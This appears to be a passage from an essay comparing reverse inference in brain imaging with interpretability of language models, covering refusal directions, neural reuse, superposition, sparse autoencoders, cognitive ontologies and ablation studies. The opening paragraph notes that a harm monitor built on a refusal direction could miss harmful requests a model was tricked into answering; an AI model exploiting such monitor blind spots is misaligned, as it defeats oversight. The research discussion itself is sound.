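Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a contrast between the two kinds of request confounds harm with refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones. This contrast alone cannot show whether the resulting direction represents the harm in the request or the refusal that follows. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a different direction for harmfulness. Pushing activations along it tended to make models treat harmless requests as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction produced refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful. A monitor that used the refusal direction to detect harm could therefore miss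 a harmful request that the model had been tricked into answering.

### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a localiser from neuroscience to 18 language models. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing the brain's responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. The team made the same comparison in the models and selected the units (single numbers in a model's activations) that responded most selectively to sentences. Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models on language tasks, whereas zeroing the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from human language areas better than random units did.

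The ablations show that these units matter, which the contrast alone could not show. It is less clear that the units have language in common. Sentences differ from lists of non-words in having familiar words, grammar, an overall meaning and a more predictable next word, and a unit could respond to any of these. Neuroscientists separate some of these properties by adding scrambled lists of real words and grammatical sentences made of invented words, which completes a two-by-two design.

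Randomly chosen units are also a weak control, because units that respond strongly to sentences may have larger activations on ordinary text, and removing them could therefore do more damage whatever their function. Units matched for typical activity would be a fairer comparison. Because a language model does nearly everything through text, poor performance on language tasks does not show that the units are specialized for language rather than for some more general operation.

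A localiser that selects a fixed share of units will do so in any model, even one with no specialised network. The team also tried localisers for reasoning and social understanding, and found specialised units in some models but not in others.

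## Regions and units that serve several functions

A contrast can show that a region is more active during one kind of task, but the region may take part in many others. Broca's area is active during language tasks, but also when people prepare movements, watch someone else act or imagine a body moving. In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) argued that this is normal, and that circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose often acquire others without losing the first.

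### Anderson's evidence for neural reuse

Anderson sorted 1,469 fMRI experiments into 11 domains, such as vision, emotion, language and mathematics, and counted the domains in which each part of the cortex was active. Of 968 small regions that were active at least once, 92% were active in two or more domains, and the average was 4.3. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, the average was 9.1. He argued that the overlap could not come from processes that most tasks require, such as seeing the stimuli, because every experiment compared a task with a control task. This argument again relies on the assumption of pure insertion, since the control tasks must remove the shared processes cleanly.

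Counting domains is also a poor measure of selectivity, because a single experiment is enough to add a domain. Suppose the experiments were spread evenly, with about 134 in each domain, and a region was active in 20% of the language experiments and 1% of those in every other domain. On average, the region would be active in 8.4 of the 11 domains, close to Anderson's figure for large regions, even though its activity would have a likelihood ratio of 20 for language.

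Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, report a better measure, which is 0 for a region active in only one domain and 1 for a region equally active in all 11. It averaged 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 smaller ones. Large regions probably score higher partly because they include neighbouring tissue with other roles, as Poldrack's larger cubes did. The smaller regions also score lower because they had only about ten experiments each, but they were still far from specialised.

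Anderson thinks that each region probably has one "working", a low-level operation that it performs every time, and many "uses", the tasks that need this operation. His evidence is that language involves more widely scattered regions than vision, action or attention. He argues that if any circuit could take on any job, a new ability would use neighbouring circuits, because long connections use more energy. This evidence is indirect, and he concedes that a region could be limited in what it can do and still have more than one working.

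One of his examples is a small area in the left precentral gyrus, a fold that contains much of the brain's motor cortex. It is active both when people sense which finger is which and when they think about numbers. To find what these tasks share, Anderson and Penner-Wilger searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated the area. Sixty were cognitive, 11 involved action, 7 perception and 2 emotion. Many required people to produce items from a category, hold back a response or keep things in order. They identified ordered storage as one of the requirements common to these tasks. If the area provides ordered storage, its activity is evidence that someone is using ordered storage, but poor evidence that they are doing arithmetic.

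In his 2014 book *After Phrenology*, Anderson concluded that researchers must curtail reverse inference. That conclusion follows for inferences about a region's uses. An inference about its working would be safe if researchers knew the working, but Anderson doubts that their usual methods can find it. Vision researchers and memory researchers each assign functions from their own field to the same region, so each label names at best one of its uses.

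Kaplan and Craver (2016), in *A registration problem for functional fingerprinting*, question the evidence that regions are functionally diverse. A functional fingerprint is a profile of how strongly a region is associated with each domain. They object that these profiles combine very different tasks, procedures and control conditions, so a region could look diverse because researchers had classified the experiments badly. For example, people who have to remember a phone number often repeat it silently, which activates Broca's area. Anderson counts this activation as a speech system reused for memory, but it could also be ordinary speech processing labelled "memory" in a database.

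### Networks, contexts and kinds of region

Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, proposes that researchers should begin with networks of regions. He discusses a region on the underside of the left temporal lobe that Cohen and colleagues identified with recognising written words, because it was more active for words than for checkerboards. The region is also active when people name pictures and colours or read Braille. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that such a region needs a more general label, "sensorimotor integration", meaning the linking of perception and action. Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex does this, so the label is compatible with any theory of reading. He compares the region to a piston in a truck with an engine brake. The piston sometimes drives the truck and sometimes slows it, and a description general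 enough to cover both would fit everything under the bonnet.

Klein would instead infer a specific function, but only within a context. If a region performs a function in one context, it performs the same function when it is active in a narrower context within the first. Hutzler similarly restricts the inference to a single task, but Klein defines the context as the network of regions working together. He treats the task only as a guide to the network, because researchers may be wrong about which tasks are alike. He would therefore check whether tasks that seem similar engage the same network before assigning functions to single regions.

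Klein applies this to the moral dilemmas. Moral decisions consistently activate the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, as do tasks in which people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He concludes that different kinds of dilemma place different demands on one network for social reasoning, whereas Greene's team had claimed that they use separate pathways.

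Anderson and Penner-Wilger's data give some support to his emphasis on networks. They counted two regions as connected if the regions were active in the same tasks more often than their separate rates would predict. For each pair of domains, they then calculated

overlap = 2 × number shared / (number in the first domain + number in the second)

The average overlap between domains was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for connections, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 in random networks of the same size. Different domains therefore share many regions but combine them differently, although the overlap in regions is only slightly greater than chance.

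Networks can have several functions too, as Anderson objected in *After Phrenology*. The regions in Klein's example are also active when people remember their own past, so his step from the network to social reasoning is a reverse inference and needs the same evidence about selectivity. The domains overlap little in their connections, which suggests that networks are more selective than regions, but researchers calculated those connections from hundreds of experiments. A single activation map shows only which regions were active, and the domains overlap more in their regions than in their connections.

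Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* defends the idea that each part of the brain contributes something distinct, but rejects "atomism", the view that a part has a fixed function that researchers can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. Under his "contextualism", a part's function can change, so researchers can still divide a system into parts with functions, but the division holds for a given context. Contextualism might be needed for the visual area MT, for example. Textbooks describe MT as representing motion, but more than 93% of its cells also respond to an object's rough distance, many of them even when nothing is moving. Activity in MT could therefore indicate motion in some displays and depth in others.

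Opponents of contextualism object that such a description does not carry over to new situations. Knowing what MT does in ten kinds of display does not show what it does in an eleventh. Burnston answers that researchers should take a known function as their starting hypothesis and test it. This is sensible advice, but it means that reverse inference can only suggest hypotheses in unfamiliar tasks, where researchers most often use it to draw conclusions. Burnston also discusses the possibility that a region carries different information in different rhythms of activity, but the fMRI signal is too slow to capture such differences.

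McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that neither Price and Friston's approach nor Klein's works for the whole brain. He thinks brain areas, like genes and organs, are multifunctional in different ways, and that each way requires its own mapping method. For example, one area might contain separate groups of neurons with different functions, while another performs a single operation for many tasks. Areas also differ in how multifunctional they are. In a statistical model of 10,449 imaging experiments, frontal and parietal regions ranged from highly specialised to highly flexible.

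McCaffrey's view is probably the most realistic of the three, but it is hard to apply. A researcher needs to know in what way a region is multifunctional before choosing a method, and the activation data may not show this. The view would also be untestable if researchers could explain every failed inference by saying the region was of another kind. They need independent evidence of which kind a region is, such as whether its functions separate when they scan it at a finer scale.

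### Superposition in neural networks

Many neurons in artificial networks are polysemantic, including BERT's neuron 221 and the ResNet-50 neuron that responded to both skiing and dogs. In their 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

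The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They proposed that a network can keep track of more properties of its input than it has neurons by storing the properties as overlapping directions. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to record whether a passage is about war, chess or cookery. It can give each subject a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

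- war: (0.87, 0.5)
- chess: (−0.87, 0.5)
- cookery: (0, −1)

To read off a subject, the network multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in that subject's direction, adds the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

| Subject of the passage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for war | Reading for chess | Reading for cookery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
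| Chess | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cookery | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| War and chess | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 has the same activation for war and for chess, so its activation alone cannot distinguish them. The network can distinguish them because neuron 1's activation differs. When a passage combines war and chess, the reading for each is half its proper strength, and when it combines all three topics, the directions cancel out.

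Superposition is therefore useful only when the properties rarely occur together. If each subject appears independently in 1% of passages, only about 1% of the passages that contain any of them contain more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all passages. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained very small networks to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. The networks stored only the two most important properties when the properties were common, but stored all five when they were rare, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

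A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. For example, a network could represent two properties across two neurons, along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions do not interfere, but both properties activate the first neuron.

In both situations the remedy is to look for directions instead of single neurons, as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, and only a few can be active at once, which suits a network that stores many rare properties. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could recover the three directions, giving each feature one meaning. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

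### How far autoencoders restore single meanings

Features are usually easier to label than neurons, but results from 2025 and 2026 show that many do not have a single meaning. Even in Tian and colleagues' favourable sample, about a third of the features had labels that scored below 0.9. Some of these features may have several meanings, while others may have poor labels. Autoencoders can also create mixed features through absorption, as when the feature for the word "short" also represents its first letter.

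Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data, and the autoencoders missed most of the directions that had generated it. An autoencoder that has no feature for a rare property can leave the property out or approximate it with features for other things, which will then be active on inputs that their labels don't describe. Nobody knows whether real language models are as hard to decompose as this data, because their true directions are unknown. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also find different features. Some features in Claude have two opposite roles.

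Another remedy is to train a model with less superposition. The neurons of the 2026 *Sparse Transformer* were easier to label than those of an ordinary model of the same width. But this does not help interpret models already trained in the ordinary way.

### One operation or several signals

A reused brain region performs one operation that serves many tasks, while superposition causes a polysemantic neuron to carry parts of many unrelated signals. The two can look the same in activation data because both respond to inputs that seem unrelated.

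This affects what their activity is evidence for. If a region always performs ordered storage, its activity shows that ordered storage is happening, and the researcher needs the context to tell whether the person is counting or recalling a list. Scanning the region at higher resolution would not help, because the same neurons do the same work in both tasks. In the superposition example, war and chess share no operation that could serve as a better label for neuron 2. The researcher also has to measure neuron 1 but doesn't need the context, because the two neurons together distinguish war from chess in any passage that contains only one of the two topics.

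Using the wrong remedy can therefore hide a function that exists. Suppose a component of a language model tracks position in an ordered list, and is active on recipes, records of chess games and league tables. Someone looking for a shared topic in those passages would call it polysemantic. A large autoencoder might then divide it into three features, one for each kind of text, and their labels would omit the operation they share. Klein gives a similar example from software. A subroutine that converts a signal into its component frequencies performs the same calculation whether an image program uses it to find detail to discard or an audio program uses it to separate channels.

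The opposite mistake is to invent a single operation that unifies separate functions. A language model asked to label a neuron that responds to war and chess might write "contests between two sides". Researchers could test this label by running passages about boxing, lawsuits and elections through the network. A neuron that represents contests should respond to all of them, while one that responds to war and chess separately would not be expected to. The test works only if the label excludes something, and a label like "sensorimotor integration" excludes very little.

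Interference is less useful for distinguishing reuse from superposition. Anderson expects tasks that share circuits to disrupt each other when people do them at the same time, but superposition also predicts interference, as in the halved readings for a passage about both war and chess.

In brain imaging, each voxel contains many neurons, so a region that seems to be reused may also contain separate groups of neurons with different functions, which a finer scan could distinguish. Some of the apparent overlap probably comes from the size of the regions, as Poldrack's cubes and Anderson and Penner-Wilger's diversity scores both suggest. Neither result shows how much overlap would remain at the level of single neurons, which fMRI cannot measure.

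## Whether the list of mental functions is the right one

A reverse inference can only identify a mental process that is on someone's list of such processes, called a cognitive ontology. When Poldrack calculated the likelihood ratio for language in Broca's area, he assumed that "language" names one kind of mental process and that BrainMap's staff could tell which experiments involved it. Bayes' theorem gives an answer even if the list is wrong, and a region may look unselective only because the category is a bad one.

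### How a bad category hides selectivity

Anderson and Penner-Wilger proposed that an area in the left precentral gyrus provides ordered storage. Suppose they are right, and that the area is active in 80% of experiments that require ordered storage and 5% of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio for ordered storage is then 16. Now suppose that a database has no entry for ordered storage but does have one for "memory", and that ordered storage occurs in 30% of the memory experiments and 10% of the others. The area's activation rates would be:

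- memory experiments: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275
- other experiments: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

The likelihood ratio for memory is 2.2, about the same as Poldrack found for language in Broca's area. Even an area that was active exactly when ordered storage occurred would have a ratio of only 3 for memory, because ordered storage is three times as common in the memory experiments as in the others.

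However, a low ratio does not prove that the category is at fault. Figdor (2011) points out in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* that when one region seems to serve many processes, researchers may have divided the brain into too few parts or the mind into too many. The ratio would be low if a region contained two groups of neurons with different functions, or if two names on the list referred to the same process.

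The list also affects how researchers interpret a single contrast. Klein describes two teams that compared brain activity when people looked at faces and at houses. Kanwisher's team thought that recognising faces was a separate process, and took the extra activity for faces in the fusiform gyrus as support for a specialised face module. Ishai's team thought that people recognise faces and houses by the same distributed process, and took the difference as information about how that process works. Repeating the contrast would not show which team is right, because they disagree about whether the two tasks engage one process or two.

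### One operation for each region

Price and Friston suggested the label "sensorimotor integration" for a region active in reading as part of a wider proposal to give each region a label that would explain every task in which it is active. Researchers could then infer the function from the activity and predict the activity from the function. The proposal would drop labels such as "recognising written words", since Price and Friston thought that reading comes from interactions between areas rather than from a single area devoted to it.

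In Poldrack's terms, they wanted labels for processes without which the region is never active. "Sensorimotor integration" might be such a label, but if nearly every task involves sensorimotor integration, its prior is already close to 1, and seeing the region active can barely raise it. Klein also objects that the label can't explain why reading activates this region rather than another. A useful label has to be broad enough to cover the region's activity and narrow enough that the process is often absent. "Ordered storage" might meet both conditions, but it came from a search of tasks that activated the area, so researchers would still need to test it on new tasks.

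### The Cognitive Atlas

Psychologists often disagree about how to define and measure the mental functions already on the list. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, collected four published definitions of working memory. One describes keeping a limited amount of information active, and another describes manipulating information to guide behaviour. They also found more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract mentions a "working memory task". Researchers who use this phrase assume that the task isolates working memory, which is in doubt for some popular tasks. In the N-back task, for instance, people say whether each item matches the one a set number of places earlier, and other researchers have questioned whether this measures working memory at all.

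Poldrack's answer was the Cognitive Atlas, an open online database modelled on the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to record what genes and their products do. The atlas separates observable tasks from mental concepts, which nobody can observe. A "measured by" link connects a concept to a contrast between two conditions of a task, rather than to the whole task, because a task involves many processes. For example, the atlas links the phonological loop, which is supposed to hold speech sounds for a few seconds, to the contrast between remembering similar-sounding and different-sounding items.

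This makes some disputes easier to diagnose. Two researchers who disagree about whether a process belongs to working memory could each list the tasks they have in mind, and might find that they differ only in how broadly they use the term. But a database entry does not show that the process exists, and Poldrack and Yarkoni accept that writing theories down formally won't resolve disagreements by itself. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* objects that most of the relationships in such databases come from psychologists' common sense, not from data.

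### Which kinds of cognitive control can scans tell apart?

Lenartowicz, Kalar, Congdon and Poldrack tested part of the list against brain data in *Towards an Ontology of Cognitive Control* (2010). Cognitive control covers the processes that keep behaviour in line with a goal. They chose four terms that often occur with it in the literature: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They collected the BrainMap contrasts meant to isolate each one, mapped how likely each was to activate each part of the brain, and trained a classifier to tell the maps apart in pairs. They included language tasks done by bilingual people as a control.

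The classifier easily separated all four from the language tasks. Klein reports that most of the four were also fairly distinct from one another, but that task switching was significantly harder to distinguish. Figdor reports that response selection stood out most clearly. The patterns overlapped considerably even where the classifier could separate them, so the team could not assign any of the four to a region of its own. The team suggested that the terms the classifier distinguished poorly might name processes that exist only in the minds of cognitive scientists.

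Figdor thinks this goes too far, and she is right. A term can do badly because researchers have measured the process badly. If laboratories use "task switching" for a loose collection of tasks, their scans will have little in common even if switching is a real process. The opposite error is also possible. If most experiments on response inhibition used a tone as the signal to stop, a classifier could recognise them from activity in the auditory cortex, and response inhibition would look like a distinct process whether or not it is one.

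Figdor wants researchers to agree on a list of tasks first. Every task called "Stroop", for instance, should have the same relevant features, and variations should have different names. A database that used "cat" for cats, for mammals and for Siamese cats would be useless, and she thinks task names have a similar problem.

### Lists built from data

Other researchers have tried to derive categories from data instead of testing existing ones. In *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping*, Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012) used a program to group words from imaging papers into topics, based on which words occurred together. One topic included "narrative", "discourse" and "comprehension", and papers on it tended to report activity in the language network of the left hemisphere. The method produced new groupings of words that psychologists already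 used.

Eich, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates*, scanned adults under 40 during 12 tasks. They started with task performance, using factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on one task do well on certain others. They found four: retrieving memories of events, reasoning, speed and vocabulary. They also found four groupings when they analyzed brain activity during the tasks. This agreement is encouraging, but the team had chosen tasks thought to involve different domains of cognition, so a process shared by those domains would be hard to find with these tasks.

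McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, argue that such methods mistake abstract mathematical entities for psychological ones. Factor analysis shows why this is a danger. Suppose that a person's score on each task is a sum of two factors:

score = a·F + b·G

The same scores are also a sum of two other factors, F + G and F − G:

score = ½(a + b)·(F + G) + ½(a − b)·(F − G)

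Both versions fit the data equally well. If F is speed and G is vocabulary, the second version describes people by their total ability and by how much faster they are than their vocabulary would suggest. Researchers choose between the versions by adding a rule, usually that each task should depend on as few factors as possible. The rule is a reasonable assumption about minds, but the scores cannot confirm it.

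### Is the argument circular?

The data for revising the list of mental functions come from experiments that researchers designed, named and coded using the old list. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, concludes that database projects cannot show how to amend the list. For example, the atlas by Varoquaux and colleagues took its labels from an existing ontology of psychological tasks, so their program could learn which scans to label "faces" but could not propose a label that was missing from the ontology.

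Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, find circular reasoning even in small experiments. Psychologists study response inhibition with both the stop-signal task, in which people have to hold back a movement they are about to make, and the Simon task, in which they have to press a button on one side when the stimulus appears on the other. To check whether the two tasks engage the same process, a researcher might ask whether they engage the same brain mechanism. But no two tasks produce identical activity, so the researcher has to decide which differences matter, and that requires already having an idea of what response inhibition is.

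The objection is weaker against testing old categories than against inventing new ones. Lenartowicz's team used the old labels, and task switching still did badly. It could have done well, so the method did not simply return what the team had put in. Burnston's claim that these projects offer no specific amendments is therefore too strong. Merging two labels that nobody can tell apart is a specific amendment, although researchers would first have to rule out bad coding.

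Brain data can also suggest splitting a category. Francken and colleagues cite a 2009 study by McDermott and colleagues, who found that remembering a list of words and remembering a childhood experience activate partly different regions, though psychologists call both "remembering". The scans alone don't show whether these are two kinds of memory or one kind applied to different material. Further experiments could show which, for example by testing people's memory for recent events and for words they learned as children. Francken and colleagues also think progress is possible despite the circle. They expect it to come from repeated small corrections to tasks, concepts and mechanisms together, and compare this to the history of measuring temperature. But they think the circle rules out rebuilding psychology from brain data alone.

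Burnston proposes a more radical remedy. He thinks that terms like "memory" and "attention" help researchers notice differences between tasks, but that only the brain's processing of information explains behaviour. On his view, there need not be any fact about which mental function a person is using. Without such facts, many reverse inferences would be neither right nor wrong. That may be true of inferences about "cognitive control", but it is hard to accept for pain, since a person in the scanner usually knows whether something hurts.

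Poldrack and Yarkoni take a middle position. If a psychological model with one parameter explained 92% of the variation in some behaviour and a model with eight parameters explained 93%, statisticians would normally prefer the simpler one. Poldrack and Yarkoni would prefer the eight-parameter model if each parameter corresponded to a known biological variable. But although they doubt that any brain region or network corresponds neatly to working memory, they would keep the term until someone had a replacement that worked better in practice. They know of no general rule for deciding when a concept is no longer useful.

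### Names for features

For a language model, an autoencoder determines the list of features, and a person or a labelling model then names them. Both steps can go wrong in ways that resemble the problems with psychology's list of mental functions.

Figdor notes that psychologists named a hypothetical process "response selection", rather than an invented word like "gyring", because the ordinary meaning of the words suggests what the process might be. The term then needs a technical meaning, which comes from the tasks used to measure the process. Most labels for neural network features have only their ordinary meaning, because nobody specifies which texts count as, say, deception.

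A labelling model also learned its vocabulary from human writing. If a network relies on a distinction that English has no short phrase for, the labelling model will probably produce the nearest familiar phrase or something vague. Label scores can show that the phrase fits badly but don't supply a better one. Burnston sees the same limitation in brain databases.

### Dictionaries that disagree

An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of features it finds, and the researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training. When Bricken and colleagues trained a small dictionary on their language model, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features responded to base64, an example of feature splitting. One was more active on the letters, one on the digits, and one on strings that encoded ordinary text.

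Splitting changes the probabilities in a reverse inference. Suppose the single feature was active on all base64 text and the three new ones are each active on a third of it. Each new feature's precision for base64 can be as high as before, but its sensitivity is only 33%. As with absorption, the inactivity of any one feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent, even though the language model has not changed.

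Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary is the complete list of basic units. They inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so the larger dictionary had captured information that the smaller one missed, rather than only splitting its features more finely. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so a feature in a large dictionary can be a combination of simpler ones. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

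Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and were trained on one part of the model Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found such differences in three language models and several autoencoder designs, although one older design was more consistent. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model uses.

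The other 70% are not necessarily noise. If a model represented a million properties and each autoencoder learned a random 131,000 of them, two autoencoders would share only 13% of their features, yet every feature in both could be real. But the same result could arise if the autoencoders divided the same activations differently, like the two versions of the factor analysis. In either case, the absence of a "deception" feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Researchers can easily check whether a feature they rely on also appears in a second training run, which is a better safeguard for a single feature than a high label score.

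### Borrowing human categories

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used psychology's vocabulary for whole groups of features. They clustered autoencoder features by which tasks activated them, much as neuroscientists divide the cortex into areas. They called the clusters parcels and gave them names such as "Contradiction Analysis" and "Key-Concept Retrieval". They then linked the parcels to broader capabilities, which they sorted into four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals from education.

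They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the best combined score for tight clusters, good descriptions and little repetition. A different score might favour a different number, so 270 is not a count of the model's functions. The parcels' descriptions predicted activity on new datasets better than descriptions based on random clusters, single neurons or keywords. Matched parcels also behaved similarly in three language models. Groups of features may therefore be more stable than single features, though the models could also agree because they were trained on similar text.

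This is good evidence that the parcels are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence for the human categories, because none of the three baselines was a rival list of functions, such as one that sorted the same features by subject matter or type of question. Parcels were also closer in meaning to the description of their own level than to those of other levels, but this may partly be because Sun and colleagues had used similarity of meaning as one criterion for linking parcels to capabilities. In a separate experiment, small networks trained on both reasoning and simpler retrieval tasks learned to reason better than networks trained on reasoning alone, even when the latter saw two or three times as many reasoning examples. Bloom's levels predict this, but so does any scheme in which finding facts comes before reasoning about them.

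NeuroCogMap also improved predictions of people's brain activity as they listened to or read natural language. This does not show that the brain and the model share the named functions, because features can predict brain activity whatever they are called. Sun and colleagues say they do not mean to imply biological equivalence.

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues borrowed a more specific idea when they interpreted part of a language model's processing as a global workspace. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s as an account of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared stage where all of them can use it. Part of this description fits almost any modern language model, because each layer adds its results to a running representation that later layers can read. Wide availability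 of information is therefore poor evidence for a workspace. Better evidence would be that only a few contents are widely used at a time, that contents compete to enter the workspace, and that the model processes much other information that never enters it.

A borrowed category should usually predict something that researchers did not use when they chose it. Working memory is a good test case because psychologists know so much about it. People remember lists of similar-sounding words less well than lists of different-sounding ones, so the Cognitive Atlas uses that contrast to measure the phonological loop. Suppose a researcher labels a group of features "working memory" because they are active when a model has to retain a list. The researcher could test the model on both kinds of list. A model that reads written tokens has no obvious reason to confuse "cap" with "cat" by their sound. If it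 recalls both kinds equally well, the features may still store information, but the researcher should not assume that anything else psychologists know about working memory applies to them.

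## What interventions add to activation evidence

Even a perfect record of when a component is active cannot show whether its activity affects behaviour. Suppose two numbers in a language model's activations are equal on every text, and later layers use only the second. Both predict the model's answers equally well, but changing the first has no effect on the answers. Guo, Li and Chen showed in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that this problem is general. Natural text moves a model's activations only in certain directions, so records of activations and outputs cannot show what a change in another direction would do. Researchers have to make the change and see what happens, or calculate its effect from the model's parameters.

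### Changing activity in brains and networks

The oldest evidence of this kind about brains comes from lesions, areas that a stroke, an injury or surgery has permanently damaged. If people with a lesion can no longer do a task, the area was probably needed for it. But if the task is hard, damage almost anywhere might affect it. To rule out difficulty as the sole explanation, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to another area impairs task 2 but not task 1. The patient H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat a string of digits but could not form lasting memories of events. Another patient, K.F., could form lasting memories but could repeat only a digit or two.

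Researchers can also briefly silence tissue with drugs or magnetic stimulation, or activate it with electricity. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus distorted the perception of faces.

The simplest intervention in a network is ablation, which fixes a component's activation at zero or at its average while the model processes the same text. AlKhamissi's team did this to the units in their "language network". Activation patching instead copies an activation from one input to another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher stores one component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps to recall where the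 landmark is. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations, as Zhao's team did with the refusal direction.

### Which premise each test supports

A reverse inference depends on how often a component is active when a given process occurs, how often it is active when the process does not occur, and the prior probability of that process. Intervening on the component mainly tests the role the researcher has assigned to it.

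| Intervention | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion or ablation | The behaviour depends on the component | How often the component is active without the process |
| Double dissociation | Two tasks depend on different components | Whether each component is also active in the task it is not needed for |
| Stimulation or steering | Activity in the component can produce the effect | Whether its ordinary activity does so, and what else activates it |
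| Activation patching | The component passes on a difference between two inputs | What it does on other inputs |

If silencing a region stops people from understanding speech, the region is probably active whenever they understand speech. That supports step 2 of Poldrack's argument, but it doesn't show that the region's activity is good evidence of understanding speech. The heart is also necessary for that, and it beats whether or not a person is listening. If a region were active in every case of language and in 90% of other cases, its activity would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 for language, even if losing the region severely impaired language.

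Stimulation comes closer to providing the evidence that reverse inference lacks, because it tests whether activity in area Z leads to process X. But the experimenter causes this activity, often at an unusual strength, and the area may do something else when it becomes active naturally.

A component can also be a good sign of a process without affecting it, just as a rash is a sign of measles but does not cause it. So if ablating a component leaves the process unchanged, this does not refute the reverse inference, though it does count against the claim that the component carries out the process.

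### Selective units that hardly matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most selective units in image networks are also the most important. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes) / (highest class average + average over other classes)

where a class is a kind of image, such as dogs. A unit with an average activity of 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs it was −0.428, so selective units there tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed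 no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity for whole classes and not for features of images, such as fur.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of selective units, which are crucial for recognising particular classes. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit cuts its accuracy on dogs from 80% to 20%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. The unit hardly matters by Morcos's measure, even though the network relies on it to recognise dogs.

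Redundancy also complicates the result, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one alone may have no effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing single units confirmed Morcos's finding, but removing many at once suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that single-unit ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They changed the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found that selectivity was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

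### The same gap in autoencoder features

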